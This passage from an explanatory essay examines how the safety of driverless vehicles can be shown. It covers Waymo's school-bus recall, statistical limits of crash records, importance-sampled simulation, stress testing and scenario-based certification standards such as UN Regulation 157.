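The expansion has already produced new kinds of failure. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded road in April 2026, although its system had identified that the water might be too deep. Waymo then removed high-risk roads from its service area. The article also reports that Waymo cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks, starting with a closed ramp in Phoenix.

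### The school buses

Waymo's cars failed to stop for school buses in Austin but hit nobody, so these failures do not affect the company's crash rates. The cars often recognised that they should stop, but not how long they should wait, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA.

This may not have been a gap in learned behaviour. The recall report also mentions features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, so a rule written by an engineer may have contributed. Either way, Waymo's testing before release had not removed the fault.

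When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. The agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before. Large-scale deployment exposed the fault partly because the cars met more school buses, and partly because it put them around people who could record what they did. The Austin bus in one later incident had several outside cameras, including some on its stop arms.

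The district had counted about two dozen illegal passes by January 2026. Waymo's figures imply about 11 injury crashes of any kind in Austin by the end of June. So the cars had broken this one child-safety law about twice as often as they had been in a crash that hurt someone.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. On 12 January, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, but it drove past after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the NTSB's investigation page, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Testing Waymo's claim that its cars do better than people around school buses would require counting how many stopped buses each group met, as well as how many it passed.

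### Did the repairs work?

The first software updates did not solve the problem. On 5 November 2025, Waymo assured the Austin school district that they were in place. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that five more violations followed and that the district then asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo did not pause its service. It finished updating the fleet on 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

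Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified in its first investigation happened after that update, according to NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*. They show that the defect remained, but they don't prove that the update made the cars worse, because the fleet was growing and people had started to watch for such incidents. Another Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Austin on 25 March 2026, the radio station Talk1370 reports.

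Later changes may have worked better. When NHTSA opened its second inquiry in November 2026, Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a car can pass a stopped bus without being cited. The best evidence would be a count of the stopped buses the fleet has met since March and a review of each recording.

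A fleet can therefore be much safer than average and still have a defect that justifies a recall. Someone who judges fleets only by total injuries could reasonably accept that defect. Under Koopman's approach, which requires a system to meet several conditions at once, the defect would disqualify the fleet as long as it remained unresolved.

### Harm that leaves no crash report

Crash rates also leave out the harm a robotaxi can do by blocking the road. When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, stalled Waymo cars delayed one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, according to HeadTopics, and at least 63 of them needed manual retrieval. Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which another driver hits a stopped robotaxi, but it would not include the death of a patient who died because a robotaxi blocked an ambulance.

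Averages can hide poor judgement even when there is a collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. HeadTopics gives the car's speed as about 17 mph, below the limit of 25. Waymo's statistics count this as one injury crash among 183. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A crash rate per million miles cannot show whether a competent driver would have gone more slowly or hit the child harder.

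### Why a good record comes too late

Before releasing its cars, Waymo argues that they are fit for release through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It then uses crash data to check that argument, rather than to justify the release.

Deployment comes before the safety record, and this order matters because the public bears the risk while the record accumulates. Waymo's 271 million miles of results did not exist when it opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020.

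A good outcome also does not show that the original decision was sound. Suppose ten companies release fleets without adequate evidence, and five of the fleets turn out to be safe. Those five will later have excellent records, although all ten companies took the same gamble. In the actual industry, Uber's programme ended after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's ended after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Waymo has the longest record partly because it kept going, so its results are weak evidence of how the next entrant will perform.

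Miles driven by earlier versions are evidence for the safety of Waymo's next release only to the extent that other evidence shows the new version is no worse. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles before the school-bus update, but that mileage could not show whether even this small change had worked.

The record can still test Waymo's method for approving its cars. The company argues that good results after each release build confidence in its safety case, and for common crashes they do. The test would be stricter if, before each release, Waymo published the crash rate it expected, so that outsiders could see when it was wrong. For rarer failures, one clear result already counts against the method, because Waymo used it to approve cars that drove past stopped school buses.

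## Can simulation supply the missing evidence?

A simulator can provide evidence about crashes without hurting anyone, before a vehicle carries its first passenger. The shuttle's software would drive through a virtual copy of the loop between the station and the hospital, while other programs controlled the pedestrians and cars around it. The operator could repeat the test after every software update. Engineers have made some simulated tests thousands of times more efficient than plain simulated driving, but it is harder to show that dangers occur as often in the simulation as on the real street.

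### Ten billion simulated miles

The simplest method is to let situations occur in the simulator as often as they do on the road, and to count the failures. As in a road test, a precise estimate requires many failures. For a failure with probability p per mile, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the sample N needed for a relative error of ε:

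N ≈ 1/(pε²).

If a system fails once in 100 million miles, roughly the rate of deaths with human drivers, estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes N = 1/(10⁻⁸ × 0.1²), or 10 billion miles, over which about 100 failures would occur. A 10% margin at 95% confidence would take about 38 billion miles.

At 25 mph, driving 10 billion miles takes about 46,000 years. O'Kelly and colleagues ran their simulator up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor, so 1,000 processors would need about a year and a half. Their runs with camera images were about 15 times slower, which could stretch this to more than 20 years. More computers would shorten the time, but a company that updates its software every week would have to repeat the work each time.

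### Importance sampling

Statisticians avoid most of this work by making dangerous situations more common in the simulator and correcting for it afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a child runs out in front of the shuttle on one trip in 10,000, and the shuttle hits the child in 1% of those cases. The true rate is then one collision per million trips. A tester can estimate it as follows:

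1. Change the simulator so that a child runs out on half of all trips.
2. Simulate 10,000 trips. A child runs out on about 5,000 of them, and about 50 end in a collision.
3. Give each collision a weight, which is the true probability of the situation divided by its probability in the simulator: 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of trips: 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million.

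Plain simulation would need 50 million trips to produce 50 collisions.

The same correction works for any mixture of situations. Let P(x) be the true probability of situation x, q(x) its probability in the simulator, and I(x) equal 1 if the vehicle fails in it and 0 otherwise. The average weighted result is

Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × I(x) = Σ P(x) × I(x).

The right-hand side is the true failure rate. Since q cancels out, the tester can choose any q for which q(x) is greater than zero in every situation x that can occur and can lead to a crash (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*).

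A poorly chosen q can mislead the tester even when it meets this condition. Suppose the shuttle is just as likely to hit cyclists without lights, who also appear on one trip in 10,000, but the tester's changes make them appear on only one simulated trip in 10 million. Each collision with one of these cyclists would have a weight of 1,000, but 10,000 simulated trips will almost certainly include none of them. The estimate will then be about half the true rate, and the tester will not be able to detect the error from the results.

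The ideal q draws only situations that end in failure, in proportion to their true probabilities. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that it would give the exact failure rate, but using it requires already knowing that rate.

### A simulated highway in California

O'Kelly and colleagues used a program to find a good q. It simulates a batch of situations, picks out the most dangerous 1%, shifts the sampling probabilities towards situations like those, and repeats. They tested two driving systems, one that relied mainly on laser sensors and one that used camera images, on a virtual two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80. Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic there drove five other vehicles. The simulator varied the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, along with 404 parameters that affected how the five drove.

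For the camera system, the program used 20,000 runs to find q. Another 50,000 runs gave an estimate of 5.9 in 100,000 for the probability of a very close encounter, with a standard error of 1.8 in 100,000. Plain simulation would have needed about 180,000 runs for the same precision, by the formula above. O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, with generally larger gains for rarer events.

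The program learned to box in the car under test and to make the vehicles behind it go 20% faster. It also produced many sideswipes, partly because the researchers measured time to collision from the car's centre, which made sideswipes look more dangerous than front or rear impacts. The definition of danger therefore affected which crashes the program looked for.

### The curse of rarity

A neural network could in principle learn a better q, but it would have to learn from crashes, and almost no simulated drive contains one. Liu and Feng, two of the researchers behind the 2023 study, call this problem the "curse of rarity". In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), they define it as events of interest being so rare, among so many variables, that most available data contain very little information about them.

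They also prove a theorem about how the rarity of critical examples affects training. Training adjusts a network's parameters in a direction that the computer estimates from a batch of examples. Suppose that critical examples make up a share 10⁻ʳ of the data, and that harmless examples contribute nothing to the direction on average, so they add only noise. If individual examples of both kinds vary to a similar degree, the estimate from all the data has at least 10ʳ times the variance of an estimate that uses only the critical examples. When one example in a million is critical, the computer therefore needs about a million times as many examples to estimate the direction equally well.

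The problem affects training as much as testing, and it gets worse as vehicles improve because their remaining failures are rarer. Liu and Feng argue that the main difficulty is rarity, not the shape of the distribution. They are right about measuring a failure rate, but how much engineers gain by fixing the failures they find still depends on how heavy the tail is.

The obvious remedy is to discard the harmless data. Liu and Feng concede that the critical data is hard to identify, and that theory offers little guidance.

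### Training the traffic to be dangerous

Feng and colleagues applied this remedy in a method they call dense reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. Here the program controls the traffic around the vehicle under test and receives a higher reward when that traffic makes the crash-rate estimate more precise.

Most of the virtual vehicles behave like recorded human drivers. At critical moments, the network sets the probability that one nearby vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. If a human would make this move with probability 1 in 1,000 and the network raises it to 1 in 10, making the move multiplies the weight of the whole drive by 0.01. Moments when all vehicles keep their natural behaviour leave the weight unchanged. The network can never set the probability to 100%, so natural manoeuvres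 can still occur.

Changing only a few moments avoids a known weakness of importance sampling. Liu and Feng's *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), an earlier version of the curse-of-rarity paper, notes that its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If each changed variable increased the number of runs needed by 10%, changing 100 variables would increase it nearly 14,000-fold.

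Feng and colleagues identified critical moments by calculating whether a crash was possible within about a second, given the traffic around the vehicle. In one comparison, discarding all other moments removed 99.3% of the training data. A network trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

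| Setting | Plain tests | Dense method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

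The real car, a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running the open-source driving system Autoware, drove on two tracks in Michigan among virtual vehicles. The researchers sent the car the positions of these vehicles by radio and drew the vehicles into its camera images.

The researchers' main claim is a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. Their results support it, but every simulated case is near the bottom of that range, and the top comes only from tests on the two tracks. In those tests, the researchers used simplified models of human driving because the realistic ones would still have required about 10,000 laps. The comparison figure of 25 million laps must be a calculation, since nobody drove that many.

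The simulated result is better supported. Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million plain tests on the two-lane highway and compared them with about 3 million accelerated ones. The accelerated traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often, but after weighting, the two methods agreed on the crash rate, the types of crash and the speeds at impact, within the precision of the tests. This is good evidence that the weighting works, but not that the virtual highway resembles a real one, because both sets of tests used the same simulator.

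The study also covers only part of what makes driving dangerous. Feng and colleagues describe six layers of driving conditions but mainly modelled two, moving objects and road geometry. They present their results as evidence about the vehicle's driving behaviour. The car received the position of every virtual vehicle by radio, so the results give little evidence of how often its cameras would miss a vehicle.

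### Searching for failures

Other methods use a simulator to look for failures without measuring how often they occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes one that looks for the most likely way a system could fail. At each moment of a simulated drive or flight, a program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step. Reinforcement learning trains the program to choose sequences that end in failure and to favour the most probable of them. Without this preference, the search would be nearly useless in traffic, because it could always produce a failure by making an oncoming car swerve into the vehicle at the last moment.

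Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and gave the near-collisions they found to its developers. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and used deep neural networks, which found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the previous search technique. But in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues report that in practice the search tends to find crashes that the car could not have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. They found a wider range of failures by adding knowledge about driving to the search.

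Even a search that always found the most likely failure would not give the failure rate. Suppose version A of the shuttle's software has one kind of failure, which occurs once per million trips. Version B has 10,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per 100 million trips. B fails once every 10,000 trips, 100 times as often as A, but the search would make B look safer because its most likely failure is 100 times rarer than A's.

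*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks, and links the last to certification. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that searches tend to settle on a single failure and leave others unexplored. A search that finds no failures also proves little, since Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such methods generally cannot prove the absence of failures.

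Searches are still very useful to engineers, who need examples of failures to fix. Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, using a version of the search that looks for situations where a new system fails and an old one does not. The shuttle's operator could run this version after every update. Each failure it found would be a reason to hold the update back, but finding none would only modestly increase confidence that the update had made nothing worse.

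### How closely must the simulator match the road?

Importance sampling reduces the error that comes from having too few runs. It can't correct an error in P, the true frequency of each situation, because every weight contains P. If children run out on one trip in 1,000 and the tester believes it is one in 10,000, the estimated rate of collisions with them will be ten times too low, however small its margin of error. If the simulator contains no workers carrying large mirrors, no choice of q will produce one. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their estimates are meaningful only to the extent that testers can estimate P.

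Mathematicians can state exactly how much a mismatch could matter. Call each mile of driving an episode, and include in its description everything that affects whether the vehicle fails. The total variation distance between simulated and real episodes is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event E:

d = max |P_sim(E) − P_real(E)|.

A failure is one such event, so the simulated and real failure rates can differ by as much as d, but no more. Suppose the simulator is perfect except that it lacks one kind of situation, which occurs once per million miles and in which the vehicle always kills someone. Then d is one in a million, and the simulator may show no deaths even though the real vehicle kills about 90 times as often as the average human driver.

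Without further evidence, d must be about one in 100 million or smaller to support a claim of one death per 100 million miles. If a simulator were correct for 99.9999% of all miles, d would still be 100 times too large.

In another way, this requirement is too strict. An observer shown one episode, equally likely to be simulated or real, can guess its source correctly with probability at most (1 + d)/2. If an observer can always recognise computer graphics, d must therefore be 1, and the limit on the error becomes worthless. Yet many visible differences, such as the exact colour of the leaves, may have no effect on the driving. Developers who rely on a simulator have to show that its remaining differences from the road do not change how often the vehicle fails. That is difficult with a neural network, because a difference that looks trivial to a person may change the network's output.

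### Checking a simulator against roads and tracks

Engineers can compare a simulator with reality in several ways. They can rebuild a recorded trip in the simulator and check whether the software makes the same decisions. They can brake a real car on a track and compare its stopping distance with the simulated one. They can also compare whole distributions of simulated and real data. O'Kelly and colleagues relied on earlier work that had checked their type of driver model against recorded traffic, comparing speeds, lane changes, hard braking and collisions.

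These checks work well for common events. But engineers need about 300 million miles of real driving for a 95% chance of seeing an event that occurs once in 100 million miles, which is slightly more than the road test the simulator was supposed to replace. Feng and colleagues write that their results can represent real-world safety because their traffic model comes entirely from recorded driving, but engineers can confirm an event's frequency from recordings only if the recordings contain it.

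A simulator can partly overcome this by building rare events out of common ones. Suppose pedestrians step out on one trip in 10,000, the radar briefly fails on one in 1,000, and the road is wet on one in ten. Engineers can measure each of these rates quickly. If the three are independent, they coincide on one trip in 100 million, and engineers can simulate that trip without waiting for it to happen. If rain makes pedestrians twice as likely to step out and the radar five times as likely to fail, the combination is ten times as common. The estimate is therefore only as accurate as the evidence about how the three are related. Gathering that evidence takes less driving than observing the rare combination, but more than measuring each rate separately.

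Validation of driver behaviour has advanced recently. The driver model by Schumann and colleagues reproduces people's crashes, which a simulator must do if it is to be used for measuring crash rates. But its tests involved only one other vehicle at a time, so they do not show how a whole street of such drivers would compare with real traffic.

Salako and Muhammad observed in August 2026 that importance sampling typically requires detailed data, fully specified prior beliefs or validated simulation models. Road testing can also depend on simulation when engineers need to work out what would have happened if a safety system had not braked. Salako and Muhammad caution that the answer depends on the model and may not be definitive.

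The best check would be to predict the crash rate in a new city from simulation alone, publish the prediction, and compare it with the actual rate over the first few million miles driven there. Accurate predictions of common crashes in several cities would be a reason to trust the simulator for those crashes, but weaker evidence for its predictions about deaths, which depend on rarer situations.

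### Simulators that learn from recordings

Developers increasingly train simulators on data instead of writing them by hand. O'Kelly and colleagues did this for the simulated drivers around the vehicle being tested, using two neural networks. One generates driving behaviour, and the other estimates whether a sample of driving came from a real recording. Training continues until the generated behaviour is hard to tell from recorded driving. They chose this technique because models that only copy recorded actions do badly in situations the recordings lack. Their virtual drivers can practise in such situations, but no recordings show whether people would behave the same way.

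A generative world model is a neural network that produces camera images and changes them in response to the vehicle's actions. A developer might ask for a flooded version of the shuttle's route, or for a man in an inflatable dinosaur costume at the crossing. Nobody has to build each object by hand, which makes the model valuable for finding failures. It may also combine familiar things in ways that never occurred in its training data.

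A learned simulator can produce a situation, but its estimate of how often that situation happens generally inherits the gaps in its data. If no recording shows two workers carrying a mirror across the road, the model's probability for that scene comes from its design and from similar scenes. A developer can make the scene appear on every second trip but cannot calculate the correct weight for the results. A model that has seen few mirrors in traffic may also draw the reflection incorrectly, and the reflection is what would confuse the shuttle.

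The gaps are most harmful when the simulator and the driving system learned from the same recordings, because the test then has the same gaps as the training, just as it would if a tenth of the data were held back for testing. A simulator trained on a wider range of material, such as general internet video, would share fewer gaps with the shuttle. It would still be a poor guide to how often events happen, since car chases, for example, are far more common in films than outside a hospital.

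A certifier can still use a simulator for the situations it represents well and keep a separate account of the rest. Suppose that situations of type j occur on a share pⱼ of trips, and the vehicle fails in a share fⱼ of them. Let m be the share of trips with a situation that the simulator lacks, and g the failure rate on those trips. The total failure rate is then

Σ pⱼfⱼ + mg.

Road logs can supply pⱼ, and simulation can supply fⱼ very precisely. Suppose the simulator covers 99.9% of the shuttle's trips, and the sum over them is one failure in 100 million. For the total to stay below one in 10 million, the shuttle can fail on no more than about one in 11,000 of the trips that the simulator doesn't cover. Running the simulator for longer provides no evidence about the failure rate on those trips, so the operator would have to learn it on the road, where only one trip in every thousand is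 of this kind.

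## Can a fixed set of test scenarios serve as the pass mark?

A certifier could write a list of dangerous situations and approve the shuttle only if it handles them all, instead of estimating how often it will fail. Driving tests for learners work in much the same way. Anyone can inspect the list, and the certifier gives every version of the software the same test. Part of a United Nations vehicle regulation is based on this idea, and Waymo ran its software through more than 13,000 scenarios before it began driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix.

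### One dangerous manoeuvre, described three ways

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) considered it too expensive to prove the safety of highly automated vehicles by distance driven, so they proposed describing test scenarios at three levels of detail in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. One example of a test scenario is a cut-in, where a slower car in the next lane moves into the space just ahead.

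- A functional scenario uses words: a car cuts in ahead of the vehicle under test on a two-lane highway. Experts can discuss it and suggest variations.
- A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges. The vehicle under test might travel at 60–130 km/h and the other car 10–40 km/h slower, with a gap of 5–50 m between them.
- A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as speeds of 100 and 80 km/h and a gap of 12 m. Engineers can run a test only at this level.

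Every logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, so testers have to choose which to run. Menzel and colleagues mention systematic ways of choosing, such as testing the ends of each parameter range, but say these lack a method for determining meaningful test coverage.

### PEGASUS and ISO 34502

The German research project PEGASUS (2019) turned the three levels into a procedure for approving a "highway chauffeur", which drives at up to 130 km/h while the person behind the wheel does something else. Göhner, Löcklin and Weyrich list five main steps in *Vorgehensweisen zum systematischen Testen auf Basis der PEGASUS Methode*: engineers define requirements, process data, build a scenario database, test the system and assemble the results into a safety argument.

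*Formalizing scenarios for safety testing* (Hungar, 2018) shows how scenarios could be used to estimate risk. Testers define a cut-in as a precise class of events, run concrete examples and pick out the critical ones. They then chart the cut-in's exposure (how often it arises), criticality and severity, do the same for other hazards such as obstructions and lane violations, and add up the risks. Including exposure makes the chart much more informative than a count of passes, but the total covers only the hazards on the chart.

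ISO published a similar process in November 2022 as the standard ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. It applies to limited-access highways, so it would not cover the shuttle's street. Developers look for reasonably foreseeable risk factors, build test scenarios from them and set an objective for the tests. The objective can be either a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour or a comparison with a model driver, in which the system must prevent any accident that a competent and careful human would have prevented.

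The scenario analysis in ISO 34502 deliberately leaves out weaknesses specific to one system, such as a learning algorithm that misclassifies an object it has detected. Regulators can therefore reuse the same list of scenarios for every manufacturer, but the list does not cover what a particular network failed to learn. Developers have to look for those gaps separately under ISO 21448.

### Which cut-ins should a careful driver survive?

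*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping on highways closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It first took effect in January 2021, and the UN treaty record lists 57 parties. A system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For cut-ins and two other manoeuvres, a collision counts as preventable if a simulated competent and careful driver would have avoided it. The regulation offers two models of that driver as guidance.

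In a cut-in, the first model works as follows:

1. The driver ignores the other car while it stays within 0.375 m of the centre of its lane.
2. Once the car goes further, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the two cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

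These values determine the smallest gap at which the driver avoids a crash, measured when the other car passes the 0.375 m mark. Let v be the difference between the two cars' speeds in metres per second, and suppose the other car keeps a steady speed and moves fully into the lane. The gap shrinks by 1.15v before the driver brakes, by 0.6v − 0.46 while the braking builds up, and by (v − 2.28)²/15.2 after that. The smallest safe gap is the sum of these three distances. The last column gives the same figure for a machine that starts braking after 0.2 seconds.

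| Speed difference | Gap the model driver needs | Gap a faster machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 4.4 m | 1.8 m |
| 20 km/h | 10.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 40 km/h | 24.1 m | 13.6 m |

The concrete scenario above, with a 20 km/h difference and a 12 m gap, is therefore preventable, and a system that crashes in it fails. With an 8 m gap, the model driver would crash too. Regulation 157 still requires the system to avoid that crash if it safely can, and the regulation's drafters expected machines to prevent some crashes that people could not.

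The second model compares the time the other car needs to move across with the time its own car needs to get past. If the paths seem likely to meet, it brakes in proportion to the danger, and it may start braking gently while the other car is still in its own lane.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real cut-ins in which American drivers had narrowly avoided a crash. They removed the driver's braking from each recording and let a model drive instead. With no braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

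The first model crashed in three of the events. It started braking later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, with a median delay of half a second. All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly. The model responds to the other car's position but does not use its sideways speed, so it reacts no faster to a violent swerve than to a slow drift. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, and once for a car two lanes away.

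When the speed difference is 20 km/h, half a second corresponds to 2.8 m of gap, so the choice of model moves the boundary considerably. With the first model as the pass mark, a system could crash where ordinary drivers did not and still pass. With the second, a system could fail for a crash that no careful person would have avoided. The sample is small and makes drivers look slightly better than they are, because a near-crash is by definition a crash that the driver avoided. That bias probably matters little, because only three of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, so they were unlikely to be unusually careful.

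The parameters testers choose to describe the manoeuvre also matter. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), the effect of this choice depends on the type of scenario, the driver model and the test criteria.

### Waymo's 13,000 scenarios

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tested its software for San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. All six authors worked for Waymo. Each scenario begins with a surprising action by another road user, such as a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked truck. Staff staged many of these events on a closed track, using mannequins for the most dangerous ones, and recorded them with the car's sensors. A simulator then fed the recordings to each new version of the software.

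The researchers sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and by who else was involved. To pass, the software had to do at least as well in every group as NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver, on both total collisions and collisions likely to cause serious injury. The researchers made NIEON respond faster in scenarios with pedestrians or cyclists, which made those groups harder to pass.

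The software met the criteria in all groups. Kusano and colleagues don't give the number of collisions, so outsiders cannot tell how narrowly it passed. A small margin would mean little, because collision scores typically varied by up to 1.5% of a group's scenarios when the researchers repeated the whole evaluation about ten times with identical software. That is five or six collisions in an average group of about 370 scenarios.

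This pass mark is looser in one respect than "avoid every preventable crash", because the software may hit someone the model driver would have missed if it does better in other scenarios in the same group. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to beat the model every time, partly because the model's result is the best of three manoeuvres (braking, swerving left and swerving right), while a real driver has to pick one.

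Scores also require interpretation. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. The old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked early and hard. The researchers judged the new behaviour more cautious and, since the group still passed, changed nothing. They may well have been right, but a certifier with only the scores would have concluded that the release was worse.

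Before launch, Waymo compared the list with events from its road tests. The researchers reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that a collision would have followed. The list did not cover 106 of them, or 25%. Almost half of the 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways.

Kusano and colleagues read this as evidence that the list already covered most such events. They added scenarios for the rest, and they believe the list converges on a representative set. But the result also shows that a list built from crash databases, years of testing and expert analysis had missed a quarter of the conflicts in which the software would have crashed. One comparison cannot establish that the list converges, but a series of them could if the share of uncovered events fell each time.

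### What would 299 passes prove?

Suppose a certifier draws 299 situations at random from the shuttle's real use, and the shuttle handles them all. By the zero-failure formula, the certifier can claim a pass rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

If an expert chose the 299 situations, the same perfect score does not support any pass rate. If the shuttle meets 1,000 kinds of situation equally often and handles only the 299 on the list, its true pass rate is about 30%, but it gets the same score as if it handled all 1,000. Running the list again would not reveal the difference. At best, a perfect score shows that the pass rate is at least the share of real use that the list represents, and nobody knows that share.

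Drawing 299 scenarios at random from Waymo's 13,000 would not solve the problem, because the result would apply only to those 13,000 scenarios, not to driving on public roads. Kusano and colleagues did not weight their scenarios by how often each occurs, and they do not claim to estimate a crash rate. They also saw little need to include many scenarios that an attentive driver would pass easily. Having few of these makes the comparison with a human more sensitive, but a learned system may fail in situations that people find easy, such as when a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume crosses slowly in plain view. Waymo relies on other methods to find such failures.

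A certifier could draw situations at random within one type, such as cut-ins. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) does this with the model driver. It estimates from data how often each combination of speeds and distances occurs, samples from that distribution and calculates the probability of a crash. A certifier could test the automated system on the same sampled situations, which would give a real failure rate for cut-ins but not for any other type.

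A strong claim also requires many random cut-ins. If dangerous cut-ins happen once every 10,000 miles, a 99% pass rate still allows one crash per million miles. Lowering the crash rate to one per 100 million miles requires a 99.99% pass rate, and demonstrating that takes about 30,000 passes in a row. Recording that many separate cut-ins would take about 300 million miles of driving, no fewer than a road test would need. However, the recordings can come from ordinary cars with human drivers, and engineers can reuse them for later versions of the software.

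Researchers have not settled how to decide when scenario-based testing can stop, how much risk remains, or how far to trust the simulator. Salako and Muhammad cite a call for a stronger statistical foundation for these judgments.

### Dangers too rare to list

People can list only the dangers they know about or can imagine. The model drivers in Regulation 157 cover a car that cuts in, a car that leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, and a car that brakes suddenly, but they don't cover two workers with a large mirror.

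A fixed set of test scenarios misses even more when it is limited to "foreseeable" events. *A Quantitative Method* defines a reasonably foreseeable event as one whose likelihood is above a threshold. Developers need some threshold because they cannot prepare for everything, but it applies to each kind of event separately. In Koopman's hypothetical fleet with a heavy tail of rare surprises, almost any threshold would exclude all 100,000 kinds of surprise, even though together they occurred once every million miles.

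Engineers can take scenarios from recorded traffic instead of inventing them. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) contains concrete scenarios for the lane-keeping regulation, taken from recorded highway traffic. Waymo found its 106 missing events in its road tests. Recordings contain combinations that no expert would have thought of, and a random sample of them also shows how common each type is. But they contain only what the recorded vehicles encountered, so a company moving to a new city needs new recordings. In Waymo's data, groups of more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in the Phoenix suburb where its service had started.

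### Tuning to the test

Engineers can also tune a system to a fixed list. Suppose the shuttle meets 100,000 equally common kinds of situation and fails in 1,000 of them. It would fail about three of 299 random tests. If its engineers patch those three failures and nothing else improves, the shuttle passes all 299 tests when they are repeated, but its true pass rate rises only from 99% to 99.003%.

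The more often engineers consult a fixed set of test scenarios, the less the result shows about situations outside that set. This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers naturally keep the changes that raise the score. Kusano and colleagues explain that Waymo can use its scenarios to check individual software changes during development, as well as for the final evaluation. They prefer a fixed set because it lets them compare one release with the next, which is difficult if the scenarios change each time.

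The usual remedy is to keep the test hidden, which Regulation 157 partly does. *The ConScenD Dataset* explains that the regulation describes its track tests only in words and leaves the exact parameters to the technical service that runs them. A manufacturer knows that the tests will include a cut-in but not at what speed or distance, so tuning the system to one concrete scenario is pointless. The manufacturer can still tune it to cut-ins in general, which is desirable but does not prepare the system for types of event that the regulation leaves out.

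A hidden test becomes less secret each time a manufacturer learns which scenarios its system failed, so certifiers need fresh scenarios. They also need to limit the number of attempts. A system with a true pass rate of 99% has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 scenarios in a fresh random sample, but a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts. A certifier could keep a fixed public list for comparing releases and draw a new hidden sample for each approval.

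### Grids that grow too fast

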